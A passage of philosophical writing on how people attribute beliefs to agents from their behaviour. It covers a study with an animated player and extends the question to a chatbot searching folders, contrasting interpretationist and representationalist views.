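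Judgements about beliefs therefore seem to follow the player's behaviour fairly systematically, roughly as an interpretationist would expect. When the player walked away from box 3, people became more confident that the player thought it was empty, and they became less confident when the player later turned back towards it.

The study can't show whether those judgements were correct. Participants earned a bonus for guessing the player's true goal, but the experimenters had no record of the player's beliefs to compare with the participants' ratings. The player was an animated figure, and the experimenters varied its moves to prompt different inferences. A simple route-finding program could have produced the same moves, and participants would presumably have rated the sentences the same way.

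People may reason similarly about a chatbot that books tickets or writes software. If it searches one folder for a file, finds nothing and opens another, an observer will probably say that it thought the file was in the first. An interpretationist would treat a long run of successful predictions from such judgements as good evidence that the chatbot has beliefs. A representationalist would also want to find a state inside it that carries the information about the folder and changes when the search fails.
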